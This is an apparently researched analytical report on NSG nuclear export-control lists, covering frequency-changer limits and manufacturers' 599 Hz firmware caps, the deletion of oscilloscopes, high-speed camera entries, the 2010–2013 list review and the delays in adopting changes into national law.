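Few catalogues use the term "frequency changer", so an exporter could easily overlook the entry. The 2012 text added a note that products sold as variable frequency drives, adjustable speed drives, AC power supplies, electronic test equipment or under several other names may meet the conditions. The note helps exporters and customs officers identify which products to check, but it does not extend controls to anything new. This guidance was needed at least in the United States because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US regulations had until then lacked even the NSG's older note that frequency changers are also known as converters or inverters.

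Another note deals with drives built into larger products, such as machine tools and vehicles. The entry covers a built-in drive only if it would meet all the conditions once removed. Even then, the whole product does not automatically need a licence. Under a general rule for the entire dual-use list, governments consider whether the controlled part is the principal element of the product and whether a buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. They weigh its quantity, its value and the know-how it contains.

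Suppose a company exports a €400,000 grinding machine with a €3,000 drive that runs at 1,000 Hz. The drive is a small part of what the customer is paying for, so it probably would not trigger a licence requirement, although the machine might need a licence as a machine tool. If the company instead exports a steel cabinet containing twelve such drives and a cooling fan, the drives are plainly the principal element, and the company could not avoid the licence requirement by calling the cabinet a ventilation system.

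The governments also extended the controls to software. Before 2012 the dual-use list had no software entry for frequency changers. The revision added three:

- software specially designed for using a controlled drive
- software or encryption keys specially designed to bring an uncontrolled drive up to the controlled level
- software specially designed to enhance a drive that is already controlled, or to release performance that the manufacturer has locked

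The middle entry makes it reasonable to count software constraints when classifying a drive. Without it, a company could sell a drive locked at 599 Hz to a foreign customer, send the unlocking key a week later, and need no licence for either. The entry requires a licence for the key, even though the locked drive can be exported without one. The list's usual exemptions for software in the public domain and software sold freely in shops still apply.

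### The matching changes to the trigger list

The dual-use entry covers general-purpose frequency changers, while the trigger list covers those especially designed or prepared for centrifuges, along with the stators (the fixed coils and cores) of centrifuge motors. In 1992 the dual-use entry explicitly excluded the specialised frequency changers, which it identified partly by distortion below 2% and efficiency above 80%.

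Jeon and Lee (2014), two specialists at South Korea's nuclear export-control institute, report in *Review on 18th Revision of "Notice on Export and Import of Strategic Items"* that the trigger list changed in much the same way.

| Trigger-list item | Old text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge frequency changers: output | 600 to 2,000 Hz | 600 Hz or more |
| Centrifuge frequency changers: frequency control | Better than 0.1% | Better than 0.2% |
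| Centrifuge frequency changers: other conditions | Low harmonic distortion and an efficiency condition | Neither |
| Motor stators: frequency | 600 to 2,000 Hz | 600 Hz or more |
| Motor stators: power | 50 to 1,000 volt-amperes | 40 volt-amperes or more |

The description of a stator's construction also changed from what stators "consist of" to what they "may consist of". The old wording could suggest that a stator built differently was exempt.

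Jeon and Lee sorted the revisions by whether they narrow the controls, broaden them or leave them unchanged. They classed the changes to frequency changers and stators as broadening, and said the new figures for frequency changers reflect up-to-date technology. They did not specify whether they meant better centrifuges, which would be a reason to control more drives, or better commercial drives, which would be a reason to expect more ordinary customers among the applicants.

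### Ordinary uses above 600 Hz

The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation lists automotive testing, turbine test benches and grinding as civilian uses of high-frequency drives. Grinding needs them because an abrasive wheel cuts well only if its rim moves fast enough, and a small wheel has to spin much faster than a large one to reach the same rim speed. A wheel 400 millimetres across has a rim speed of about 19 metres a second at 900 revolutions a minute. A wheel 10 millimetres across, small enough to finish the inside of a hole, needs 36,000 revolutions a minute to match that, which requires a 600 Hz drive if the motor has two poles.

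High frequency does not always mean high speed, however, because a motor's speed is inversely proportional to its number of poles, and many motors have more than two. At 600 Hz, a two-pole motor turns at 36,000 revolutions a minute, but a ten-pole motor turns at only 7,200. An electric car with an eight-pole motor needs 800 Hz to reach 12,000 revolutions a minute. Its inverter could therefore meet the frequency condition even though the motor turns at a third of the two-pole motor's speed.

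This is a serious argument that the entry is likely to cover products it wasn't meant to control. Electric cars were rare in 2012, and manufacturers now sell millions a year. Under the rule on built-in drives, a finished car should need no licence, but an inverter sold as a spare part could need one if it also meets the condition on frequency control. The governments could have reduced the problem by basing the limit on motor speed, but a drive's manufacturer often doesn't know which of many possible motors the customer will connect, whereas the drive's frequency is printed on its data sheet.

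### Drives that stop at 599 Hz

The United States applied the new text from August 2014. The European Union followed in December, and China introduced similar rules in 2015, according to the trade article *High-frequency drive users*. Manufacturers then had to apply for licences or change their products, and many changed their products.

In *Dual Use Changes* (2014), Kollmorgen, a manufacturer of motors and drives, announced new firmware (the software that runs inside a device) that lowered the frequency limit of two product lines to 599 Hz. The company explained that without the change, its products "would become dual use goods" in both the US and the EU. This implies that the revised controls would have covered drives that were previously uncontrolled, even though they could already run above 600 Hz. The notice does not identify which of the old conditions for control the drives had failed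 to meet.

The German manufacturer Lenze did the same. Lenze's *Dual-use regulation*, a page of customer advice, explains that its capped inverters need no explicit export licence and that the company can also send them abroad as spare parts. *Configuring the motor control*, part of a manual for one of Lenze's servo inverters, gives a cap of 599 Hz for devices supplied from the middle of 2015. The export rules thus reduced the standard version's maximum frequency by 70%, from 1,999 Hz, though customers with certain applications can still ask for the faster version.

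Some companies set the cap lower than they had to. Controls, Drives & Automation reported that Control Techniques, part of the American company Emerson, limited its Unidrive M range to 550 Hz when the range launched in 2012, in anticipation of the new legislation, and revised older models to match. *Approvals and Certifications*, part of a Danfoss drive manual, gives a limit of 590 Hz "due to export control regulations".

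The caps seem to have hardly affected most customers. At 599 Hz a two-pole motor turns at 35,940 revolutions a minute, only 60 fewer than at 600 Hz. Kollmorgen expected most of its customers to notice no difference, and Beckhoff, another German manufacturer, says that 599 Hz is enough for every motor in its AMP8000 range. Both companies have an interest in reassuring their customers, but Beckhoff would struggle to keep selling drives that could not run its own motors.

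Customers who need more than 600 Hz must buy a licensable version. Beckhoff sells its AX5000 servo drives in both versions, which differ by one digit in the type code (*Dual Use*). KEB Automation (2022) identifies its licensable drives on quotations, order confirmations, invoices and delivery notes. Companies that build drives into their own machines must make a separate check when they export, and Control Techniques has warned them that this is their responsibility, not the drive manufacturer's.

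The caps' value for non-proliferation depends on how hard they are to bypass. KEB Automation states that customers cannot change the limit, and that a capped drive reports an error and cuts its output if the frequency goes above 599 Hz. This is the manufacturer's own claim, and the strength of such locks presumably varies between companies and product generations. Capped and uncapped drives often have the same hardware, so a licensing system that used to depend on the physical product now depends partly on firmware. The export control on unlocking software helps by restricting companies that sell keys, but it is much weaker against a buyer whose engineers can unlock the drive themselves.

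Older drives are another gap. According to Beckhoff, the first hardware version of the AX5000 with serial numbers below 68,000 falls under the controls. The dual-use list also covers second-hand goods, so a factory needs a licence to sell such a drive abroad, but it may well not know this when clearing out old equipment.

A fixed minimum of 600 Hz should have covered a growing share of drives, as with the stirrers, but manufacturers moved standard products to just below the limit. This kept the share of controlled drives down without any change to the list. Chip companies later designed AI processors to fall just below export limits too, but most drive buyers had no use for the performance they gave up.

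### The drives at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and its code provides evidence about the drives in a real enrichment plant. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, reports that the software checked for frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Tehran. It acted only when the converters were running at frequencies within the NSG's old range of 600 to 2,000 Hz.

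The code shows what its writers expected to find, which is strong but indirect evidence of what was installed. It does not show how the Finnish drives reached Iran or whether they met the old conditions on distortion and frequency control. If they did not meet those conditions, the 1992 text had missed goods that mattered. If they did, the text covered them and the failure lay in licensing or enforcement, which changing the figures would not fix. An export limit on finished drives does not apply to those made in Iran, although it may make it harder for a domestic manufacturer to buy foreign drives to study and copy.

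### Under-capture and its price

The 2012 revision mainly addressed the problem of drives that the earlier controls had missed. All but two of its changes to the technical conditions extended the controls. The exceptions were the requirement that a drive be usable with a motor and the removal of "capable of", which left room to recognise a manufacturer's cap. The most important change removed a test of output quality that had little to do with whether a drive could turn a centrifuge at the right speed.

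As commercial drives improved, the governments kept the 600 Hz minimum for frequency changers and made the other conditions for control easier to meet. This was probably the right choice, because a higher minimum would also have lifted controls on some of the drives they were worried about. They did relax some other entries in the same wider review. Jeon and Lee report that the trigger list's entry on neutron instruments had been covering items in general use, so the governments narrowed it to neutron detectors.

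This led to more over-capture, at least at first. Kollmorgen's notice is direct evidence that ordinary industrial drives would have become controlled. The rule on built-in drives and the acceptance of software caps then removed much of that burden. How much remains is hard to judge, since neither the NSG nor the manufacturers have published figures for licence applications or for sales of drives above 600 Hz. The remaining burden falls mostly on the makers of fast spindles, test benches and inverters for motors with many poles, who need the higher frequencies and so cannot avoid the licence by capping them with a firmware update.

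## Oscilloscopes and high-speed cameras

When frequency changers improved, the NSG rewrote their entry but kept the 600 Hz minimum. Member governments agreed to remove oscilloscopes from the dual-use list entirely in May 1997, a little over four years after the controls started. High-speed cameras, which they had listed for much the same reason, stayed on the list.

### Recording very short events

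In a test of an implosion system, everything of interest happens within microseconds (millionths of a second), and the explosion usually destroys the equipment closest to it. The signals from a nuclear explosion can be even shorter. Experimenters therefore need instruments that capture the event the first time, or they learn little more than whether the device went off.

The NSG's 1992 list puts high-speed cameras under "implosion systems development equipment" and oscilloscopes under "nuclear testing equipment and components". An oscilloscope shows how a voltage changes over time. An analogue model steers a beam of electrons across a screen, while a digital model measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores the numbers. The NSG put transient recorders, which also capture brief signals, in the same entry as oscilloscopes.

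### The oscilloscope limits of 1992

The IAEA circular of 1992 sets a separate limit for each kind of instrument.

| Instrument | Needs a licence if it has |
|---|---|
| Analogue oscilloscope, single unit | Bandwidth of 1 GHz or more |
| Analogue oscilloscope, modular | Main unit of 1 GHz or more, or plug-in modules of 4 GHz or more |
| Analogue sampling oscilloscope | Effective bandwidth above 4 GHz |
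| Digital oscilloscope or transient recorder | More than 1 billion samples a second from a single event, 8 bits or more, and 256 or more stored samples |

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which the trace keeps at least 70.7% of its full height. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles a second. Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate the fastest rise in voltage that an instrument can follow:

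rise time ≈ 0.35 ÷ bandwidth

At 1 GHz this comes to 0.35 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), in which light travels about 10 centimetres.

Sampling oscilloscopes probably got the looser limit of 4 GHz because they work only on signals that repeat. They take one measurement per repetition, each slightly later in the cycle, and combine the measurements to reconstruct the signal. They can therefore record the signal from a radio transmitter but not one from an explosion, which happens only once.

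A digital instrument had to meet all three conditions. Eight bits divide the voltage range into 256 levels, and 256 samples taken a nanosecond apart cover about a quarter of a microsecond. Cheaper memory and electronics made the resolution and memory conditions easy to meet, so the sampling rate probably soon became the only condition that mattered.

The digital limit was also much stricter than the analogue one, although both used the figure of one billion. A digital oscilloscope needs more than two samples per cycle to record a signal correctly, so at a billion samples a second it can handle only frequencies below 500 MHz. Manufacturers usually leave a wider margin, and at five samples per cycle the same rate is enough for only 200 MHz.

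| Instrument | Bandwidth | Samples a second | 1992 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | 900 MHz | None | No licence |
| Digital, 8-bit | 200 MHz | 1 billion | No licence |
| Digital, 8-bit | 200 MHz | 2 billion | Licence needed |

The analogue instrument follows signals more than four times as fast as either digital one, yet it needs no licence. As customers switched from analogue to digital, the controls would have covered slower instruments even without demand for faster ones. The drafters may have set a stricter digital limit because a stored record is easier to analyse than a trace on a screen, but they did not publish their reasons.

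### The removal of 1997

The limits had not changed by March 1996, when the IAEA published the amended machine-tool entry. The NSG agreed to delete the oscilloscope entry in May 1997, and the United States and the European Union changed their own lists that August. The IAEA did not publish the new edition of the NSG list, Rev.3, until February 1998, as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1998). Dating the decision from the IAEA's editions therefore puts it about nine months too late.

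In their covering notes, the governments attributed the deletion to "developments in nuclear-related technology", the same phrase they had used for machine tools in 1995. They did not specify which developments, and the NSG published no fuller explanation.

The US Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a press release that mass production and relatively low prices had greatly increased worldwide demand for digital oscilloscopes. Customers used them to test and repair telecommunications equipment, computers and consumer electronics. The bureau expected its new rule to cut the licence applications it received by more than 11%.

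That is a large share for one kind of instrument, and it is more direct evidence of over-capture than anything available for machine tools or frequency changers. The bureau was announcing its own reform, so it had some reason to make the change sound worthwhile. The same rule also eased controls on nine countries that had signed the NPT, which may account for a little of the reduction. Even so, officials had been spending time on roughly one application in nine for a product that repair shops were buying. The press release does not give the number of refusals, so we cannot tell how many suspicious buyers officials had found among the applicants.

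The bureau estimated that the world market for oscilloscopes was worth $50 million to $100 million a year and that American manufacturers held more than 70% of it. That total seems low for all oscilloscopes, so the estimate may cover only the faster models. Either way, American companies bore most of the burden of the control and had the most to gain from its removal.

### National controls after 1997

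The United States agreed to the deletion although, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Liberalization of Export Controls for Oscilloscopes* (1997), the administration still had concerns about the value of oscilloscopes in testing nuclear weapons. It proposed a statement, which the NSG approved, committing members to use whatever legal powers they had to keep oscilloscopes from being diverted to that use. The United States, Britain and Switzerland also agreed to keep national controls. They were the only countries that produced and exported the oscilloscopes concerned, so their agreement could cover the whole supply.

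In August 1997 the United States greatly narrowed its control. Exporters had needed a licence for every country outside the NSG, but now they needed one only for countries of nuclear concern and countries that the United States regarded as supporting terrorism. The rule's country table marks eight states as of nuclear concern: Cuba, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan. It does not mark China, which had not yet joined the NSG, so this nuclear control no longer applied to sales there.

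The bureau copied the 1992 limits, including one billion samples a second, into the new national entry and kept them there for nineteen years. Because the entry applied only to certain destinations, it spared most ordinary customers from licensing without clearing any fast oscilloscope for every buyer. Limiting a control by destination is an alternative to relaxing its figures, and it works better when the buyers of concern are concentrated in a few countries.

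The arrangement lasted until November 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security ended the nuclear control in its *Commerce Control List* (2016) to make its rules more consistent with those of the other supplier countries. By then no other NSG member, including Britain and Switzerland, still required a licence for these instruments on nuclear grounds.

This change had a limited effect. The old limits moved into another American entry, which still requires a licence on anti-terrorism grounds for some destinations. Embargoes and other controls already covered most of the countries affected. The bureau expected the rule to make a significant difference only for sales to Iraq, Israel, Libya and Pakistan, counting both oscilloscopes and the other items it covered. The rule also added a small control in February 2017, when it placed software for developing, producing or using these oscilloscopes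 under the anti-terrorism entry.

Some fast recorders also remained on the American list under a separate national security entry, which carries out decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Removing oscilloscopes from the NSG list removed the nuclear reason for controlling them, but manufacturers still had to check the other entries.

By the time the nuclear control ended, fast oscilloscopes no longer came from only three countries. Yokogawa's *DL9140 HTS & ECCN*, an export classification page for one model, gives Japan as its country of origin. The company's related DL9000 series includes 500 MHz, 1 GHz and 1.5 GHz models. To record a single event at 1 GHz, a digital instrument must take more than 2 billion samples a second, at least twice the 1992 limit. Hobbyists can now afford oscilloscopes that take more than a billion samples a second.

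### Cameras with mirrors and cameras with electronics

High-speed cameras come in two main types. A framing camera takes a series of separate pictures of the whole scene but misses what happens between them. A streak camera records one line of the scene without a break. It views the event through a narrow slit and sweeps that line of light sideways, so that position across the image shows time.

Film cannot move through a camera fast enough for these events, so designers kept the film still and used a rapidly spinning mirror to sweep the image across it. The 1992 list covered rotating-mirror cameras in one entry and electronic cameras in another.

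| Camera | Limit in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Mechanical framing camera | More than 225,000 frames a second |
| Mechanical streak camera | Writing speed above 0.5 mm per microsecond |
| Electronic framing camera | Exposure of 50 nanoseconds or less |
| Electronic streak camera | Time resolution of 50 nanoseconds or less |

The two limits on framing cameras apply to frame rate and exposure time. The frame rate determines the time from the start of one picture to the start of the next, and the exposure time determines how much a moving object blurs in each picture. At 225,000 frames a second, a new picture starts every 4.4 microseconds. A detonation wave moving at 8,000 metres a second travels about 36 millimetres in that time. During a 50-nanosecond exposure it travels 0.4 millimetres, so the picture is fairly sharp.

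The governments kept all four figures but revised the text around them. In 1992 the entry on mirror cameras covered their "parts", and gave specially designed electronics and rotor assemblies as examples. By 1996 it covered only "specially designed components", which made it clearer that an ordinary bolt or lens from such a camera was not controlled. The change was modest, since it did not release any faster cameras from the controls.

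The NSG dropped oscilloscopes from its list but continued to control other test equipment. When it reorganised the whole list in 2000, it moved photomultiplier tubes (sensitive light detectors) and fast pulse generators, which had once been listed alongside oscilloscopes, into the same section as the cameras. The South African Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002), which put that edition into South African law, includes both camera entries and no entry for oscilloscopes. The camera entries did not change in the next edition. Its covering notes, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2003), report amendments on nuclear terrorism and one technical note on measuring machines.

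### Solid-state cameras and the gap between the entries

A solid-state camera forms its image on a chip. In 1992, the electronic entry already covered "solid-state imaging devices" with an image-gating time below 50 nanoseconds if they were specially designed for a controlled framing camera. Gating acts as a shutter by switching the device's sensitivity to light on and off.

The entry was not written with a chip camera in mind that takes pictures very quickly without such short exposures. Four hypothetical framing cameras illustrate how the 1992 and 1996 texts would have applied.

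| Camera | Frames a second | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating mirror | 200,000 | 1,000 ns | No licence |
| Rotating mirror | 500,000 | 500 ns | Licence needed |
| Solid-state | 1,000,000 | 200 ns | No licence |
| Solid-state | 10,000 | 40 ns | Licence needed |

The third camera is twice as fast as the second and has a shorter exposure, but neither entry covered it. It has no rotating mirror, so the frame-rate limit did not apply, and its exposure is too long to have met the electronic limit. This is under-capture, as with the steel bowl in the stirrer example.

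Reducing the figure of 225,000 would not have closed this gap, because it applied only to mechanical cameras. Governments could close the gap by applying the frame-rate limit to all cameras, whatever their mechanism. They would also have to consider software, since a camera's shortest exposure may be a setting that the manufacturer can lock and later unlock, as with the 599 Hz drives.

### When deletion makes sense

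The oscilloscope entry, by contrast, covered too many ordinary instruments. The NSG could have raised the digital limit to, say, 5 billion samples a second, but, as with the stirrers, that would also have lifted controls on instruments good enough for weapons testing. A higher limit makes sense only if a faster recording is much more useful to a weapons tester, and the governments never published a claim that it is.

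They also could not easily exempt harmless models by type, as they had done with gear-cutting machines, because a phone manufacturer and a weapons laboratory can use the same oscilloscope for the same purpose, recording a fast voltage. The difference is the buyer, so it was reasonable to move from a control on the product to controls on particular destinations and a general duty of vigilance. The drawback was that a buyer in an uncontrolled country could now obtain a useful instrument without an official reviewing the sale first.

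Commercial progress probably didn't overtake the camera entry as it did the oscilloscope entry because the camera entry covers very short exposures. A camera with an exposure of 50 nanoseconds collects only one twenty-thousandth of the light it would collect in a thousandth of a second, so it needs an extremely bright subject or an intensifier. Makers of ordinary cameras have little reason to add an intensifier, even as their chips improve. Oscilloscope makers, by contrast, had to keep increasing the sampling rate of even their ordinary models because their customers' computers and telephones were getting faster.

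## The 2010 to 2013 review and the time revisions take

Until 2010 the NSG dealt with outdated entries when governments raised them, an approach Evans describes as ad hoc. This is how oscilloscopes left the list in 1997 while cameras kept their old limits. In 2009 a working group of technical experts on isotopes and enrichment suggested that the NSG revise both of its lists, partly because some of the limits were no longer relevant. Governments agreed to a full review at their 2010 meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand, and completed it in Prague in June 2013.

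Governments mostly tightened the limits, even though commercial products had by then been improving for two decades. Some governments took years to put the changes into law.

### Proposals, sessions and consensus

Before the review, governments had no standard form for proposing a change. The experts drew one up in 2010, and each proposal then had to give:

- its theme, the government making it, and whether it would add, delete or modify an entry
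- a short description
- the existing text and the proposed text
- the reason for the change
- any related entries it might affect
- the item's non-nuclear uses, and the effect on trade in it

Suppose a government learns that a suspicious buyer wants filament-winding machines just short of the minimum length in the entry. These machines wind fibre around a form to make pipes and pressure tanks. The government would mark its proposal as a modification, state the current and proposed minimums, and give its reason. It would then check related entries, such as the one for composite tubes, and describe the ordinary trade in pipes and tanks that a lower minimum would affect.

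Governments had to support their reasons with outside scientific evidence. The reasons included new developments in a technology, gaps that enforcement had exposed, differences from other groups' lists, experience with sanctions, and intelligence that countries were seeking equipment the lists did not cover. Only the first of these is closely related to commercial progress, and it can justify a stricter limit as easily as a looser one.

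The experts held nine official sessions of about a week each. They also held informal meetings that not every government attended, and exchanged views through a secure website. They considered about 120 proposals, most to modify an entry, some to add one, and only a few to delete one.

Evans reports that governments approved 54 changes across the two lists, and the NSG gives the same figure in the 2026 IAEA circular. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission counts 53 in its consultation paper, *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*. The difference may only reflect different ways of counting amendments that affect several entries. By either count, fewer than half of the proposals led to a separate change, although governments may have merged some of them.

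The experts could only recommend changes, and the governments had to agree by consensus to adopt them. One government's objection is therefore enough to keep a limit where it is, whether that limit is too strict or too loose. If one government wants to lower a limit on steel strength from 2,050 to 1,900 megapascals and another wants to raise it to 2,100, it stays at 2,050 until all the governments agree on a new figure.

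A government may object to a list change for reasons unrelated to the item. According to Evans, several states in the export control groups have vetoed every list change in a given year to make a larger political point. No member seems to have done that in this review, although the members had a serious political dispute at the time. Arms Control Today's *NSG Revises List, Continues India Debate* reports that they were split over admitting India, which has never joined the NPT. They finished the list without resolving that dispute.

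The Wassenaar Arrangement uses a longer form, with fields for whether states outside the group supply the item, whether governments can realistically control it, and when they should review the entry again. The NSG form has none of these fields. A government could still raise foreign availability when giving its reasons, but no entry came with a review date.

### Lower limits and new entries

The governments adopted many of the dual-use changes in June 2012, at the same meeting where they rewrote the entry for frequency changers. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the old and new limits when it added the new ones to American law.

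| Item | Old limit | Limit from June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel: tensile strength | 2,050 megapascals or more | 1,950 megapascals or more |
| Copper vapour lasers: average power | 40 watts or more | 30 watts or more |
| Filament-winding machines: tube length | 600 mm or more | 300 mm or more |
| Filament-winding machines: tube diameter | 75 to 400 mm | 75 to 650 mm |
| Bellows-sealed scroll pumps and compressors | No entry | 50 cubic metres an hour or more, with two further conditions |

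Maraging steel is a very strong alloy that manufacturers also use for aircraft parts and tooling. Its tensile strength is the greatest pull it withstands per unit of cross-section before breaking. The new limit is about 5% lower than the old one, so it also covers steels with strengths between 1,950 and 2,050 megapascals. The laser limit fell by a quarter and the minimum tube length by half.

Raising the maximum tube diameter probably mattered less than halving the minimum length. The old text already covered machines that could wind both 400-millimetre tubes and wider ones, so the higher maximum adds only machines whose narrowest tube is wider than 400 millimetres. The new minimum length adds every machine whose longest tube is between 300 and 600 millimetres, provided it meets the other conditions.

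Scroll pumps move gas with two interlocking spirals, and laboratories buy them because many models need no oil. The new entry also requires a pressure ratio of at least 2 to 1 and certain materials on every surface that touches the gas. These conditions exempt some ordinary pumps, but the materials requirement, like the steel-bowl requirement for stirrers, also exempts any pump with other materials on those surfaces.

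Another change closed a similar gap. The old entry for pressure transducers, which measure pressure, covered only those that produced an electrical signal. The new entry covers any signal, so a manufacturer can no longer avoid the control by using, for example, an optical output. The governments also added certain pulsed carbon monoxide lasers and equipment for more methods of separating lithium isotopes.

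In 2012 the NSG removed ammonia synthesis converters, which can be part of a heavy-water plant, from the dual-use list, but the trigger list now names those made for heavy-water production. Someone who counted only deletions from the dual-use list would therefore overestimate how much the NSG decontrolled.

The trigger list changed in the same direction. Jeon and Lee's tables have nearly 50 lines for changes that broaden its controls and six for changes that narrow them. A single decision can take up several lines, as raising the maximum diameter of centrifuges from 400 to 650 millimetres takes up six, but that is not enough to explain the imbalance.

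Two of those changes lowered quantity limits. The threshold above which zirconium tubes for nuclear fuel need a licence fell from 500 kilograms a year to 10 kilograms. Jeon and Lee explain that a state could have bought 400 kilograms from each of several suppliers without exceeding the old limit with any of them. The limit for nuclear-grade graphite fell from 30 tonnes a year to 1 kilogram.

Governments lowered the minimums, presumably because they had concluded that lesser goods were good enough for the uses they feared. The changes don't look like a response to better products on the market, because governments would have had to raise the minimums to keep covering the same share of steel or lasers as manufacturers improved them. Lower limits and better products both increase the share of ordinary goods that need a licence.

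### The case for few decontrols

Participants told Evans that the lists should stay "non-proliferation proof", and that governments could consider economic interests when deciding on licences. They relaxed an entry only if its wording was itself a burden on industry. The old trigger-list entry for neutron instruments is probably an example, because it covered equipment in general use.

This approach makes sense because a licensing officer knows who the buyer is and what the buyer claims to want, while the drafters of a list know only what the product can do. Deleting an entry is also hard to undo, because every member government has to agree to restore it. A cautious government therefore has reason to keep an entry it isn't sure is needed.

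However, much of the burden of a control falls on exporters before an officer considers their applications. Suppose a pump manufacturer has 300 export orders a year that need a licence, and each application takes its staff six hours. That comes to 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one employee. A generous licensing policy reduces delay and uncertainty, but the manufacturer would spend those hours even if the government approved every application the same day.

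Licensing also burdens the offices that do it, as American officials found with oscilloscopes. An officer who reads applications from repair shops has less time for doubtful ones, so keeping a useless entry on the control list can make the rest of the system slightly less effective. The manufacturers that capped their drives at 599 Hz also seem to have thought licensing was expensive enough to justify redesigning a product.

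Governments sometimes exempt goods from licensing instead of judging each application. In its consultation paper, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission proposed exempting thorium in lamps and welding rods, and tritium in watches and compasses, to spare companies an unnecessary burden. The American exemption for NSG members other than China also removes the need to apply. Such exemptions may be the best defence of the participants' position, since a government can relieve harmless trade on its own without asking the whole group to delete an entry.

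The evidence from the review suggests that the burden on industry was small. The Canadian regulator expected minimal overall change for its licensees, though it was still asking them how many hours they would spend and at what wage. Jeon and Lee found that most of the trigger-list changes would not affect South Korean industry, apart from exporters of fuel cladding and graphite. Only one Korean company could make the cladding. But the trigger list covers specialised nuclear goods, so changes to it were likely to affect few companies. The dual-use changes affect many more, and neither government published an estimate for those alone.

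The participants' reasoning therefore works well for goods with few ordinary buyers, such as copper vapour lasers. It is weaker for goods that thousands of companies trade, where a licence requirement is costly even if officials approve every application. Evans reports that commercial concerns never stopped governments from reaching a decision during the review. Governments may have shown restraint, or they may have counted on the exemptions and licences they could grant at home.

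The small number of decontrols seems to be due more to how few deletions governments proposed than to the need for consensus. Proposals to delete an entry often start with companies whose products it covers, so deletions depend partly on how well those companies can reach their governments. In 2014 Jeon and Lee were still recommending that South Korea set up a regular channel for companies to do this. The NSG held workshops with industry representatives in November 2019 and April 2024.

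### From agreement to national law

Members understand that they should put an NSG decision into national law quickly. The Canadian regulator refers to "best efforts", and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014) states that governments should act as soon as possible after approval. The time they have taken has varied enormously.

| NSG decision | Change | National law | Delay |
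|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Oscilloscopes removed | US and EU, August 1997 | 3 months |
| June 2005 | Five-axis clause for machine tools | US, August 2014 | Just over 9 years |
| December 2009 | New standard for measuring machines | US, August 2014 | More than 4½ years |
| June 2012 | Frequency changers | US, August 2014 | Just over 2 years |
| June 2012 | Frequency changers | EU, December 2014 | 2½ years |
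| June 2013 | Last trigger-list changes of the review | South Korea, January 2014 | 7 months |
| June 2013 | Last dual-use changes of the review | US, August 2014 | 14 months |
| June 2019 | Later amendments | US, August 2023 | Just over 4 years |
| June 2022 | Later amendments | US, August 2023 | 14 months |
| July 2023 | Composite tubes and two other entries | UK, May 2025 | 22 months |
| July 2024 | Amended dual-use list | EU, November 2025 | 16 months |

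The American dates cluster because officials save up decisions and adopt them together. The August 2014 rule carried out decisions from four years. The August 2023 rule, described in *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, carried out decisions from two. A change agreed too late for one rule can wait years for the next.

Part of the delay comes from ordinary lawmaking. Canada planned to collect comments on its discussion paper, publish a draft, take more comments and then publish the final regulations. In the EU, the Council and the Parliament have two months to object before an update can take effect, according to the European Commission's *2024 update EU control list dual use items* (2024). The Commission posted that notice on 1 October 2024 for an update that carried over NSG lists dated July 2023, so those changes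 took at least fifteen months.

Procedure cannot explain the nine-year delay, however, because the same country completed the oscilloscope change in three months. American manufacturers had much to gain from that change, but the five-axis clause had no such supporters. The delay probably did little harm, because the clause added little apart from hexapods.

The changes of 2012 and 2013 were more urgent. In September 2014, King's College London's *US adopts updated NSG control list* (2014) noted that the EU had fallen behind and that the UN had not yet added the new lists to its sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The IAEA had published the complete dual-use list in November 2013. For more than a year after that, a buyer could read exactly which goods the NSG now wanted to control and order them from a country that had not yet changed its law. Only a catch-all power could stop such a sale.

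King's College London also pointed out that uneven adoption costs companies money. An exporter with factories in several countries has to follow several versions of what should be one list, and it may need a licence for a product that a foreign competitor can ship without one. This works against the NSG's aim of keeping non-proliferation conditions out of commercial competition.

Slow adoption can prolong over-capture too. The United States had already decided not to require nuclear licences for most NSG members when Estonia, Lithuania and Malta joined in May 2004, but it did not remove the requirement for these three until the rule of August 2014. For ten years, American companies needed licences to send listed goods to countries that applied the same controls.

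Copying a list into national law can also introduce mistakes. Canada's entry for vacuum pumps referred to pumps that could reach a vacuum better than 10⁴ torr, when the correct figure was 10⁻⁴. Ordinary air pressure, at 760 torr, already meets the 10⁴ condition, so that condition excluded no pumps until the regulator noticed the missing minus sign. The entry's conditions on size and pumping speed still excluded most pumps.

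Evans argues that a good definition should stay usable for at least as long as governments take to change it. By that standard, the limits set in the review had to last about five years, from the experts' suggestion in 2009 to American law in 2014. A product that improves by 5% a year gains about 28% in that time, and a carefully chosen limit would probably still be usable, but a product that doubles in performance every two years becomes nearly six times as good.

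### The list after 2013

At the Prague meeting, governments created a permanent Technical Experts Group to keep the lists up to date. The NSG's Consultative Group, which meets between the annual plenaries, can ask the experts whether to add or delete entries, whether limits have become obsolete, and whether the lists take proper account of new technologies. The experts meet only when needed and have no fixed schedule for reviewing every entry, so a limit that nobody complains about can stay in place for decades without anyone checking it.

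The NSG now posts agreed changes on its website every year and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explained at that year's NPT review conference that each government may act on the annual notice or wait for the IAEA edition. A government that waited for the IAEA to publish the July 2023 changes could not begin applying them until 21 April 2026, nearly three years after it had agreed to them.

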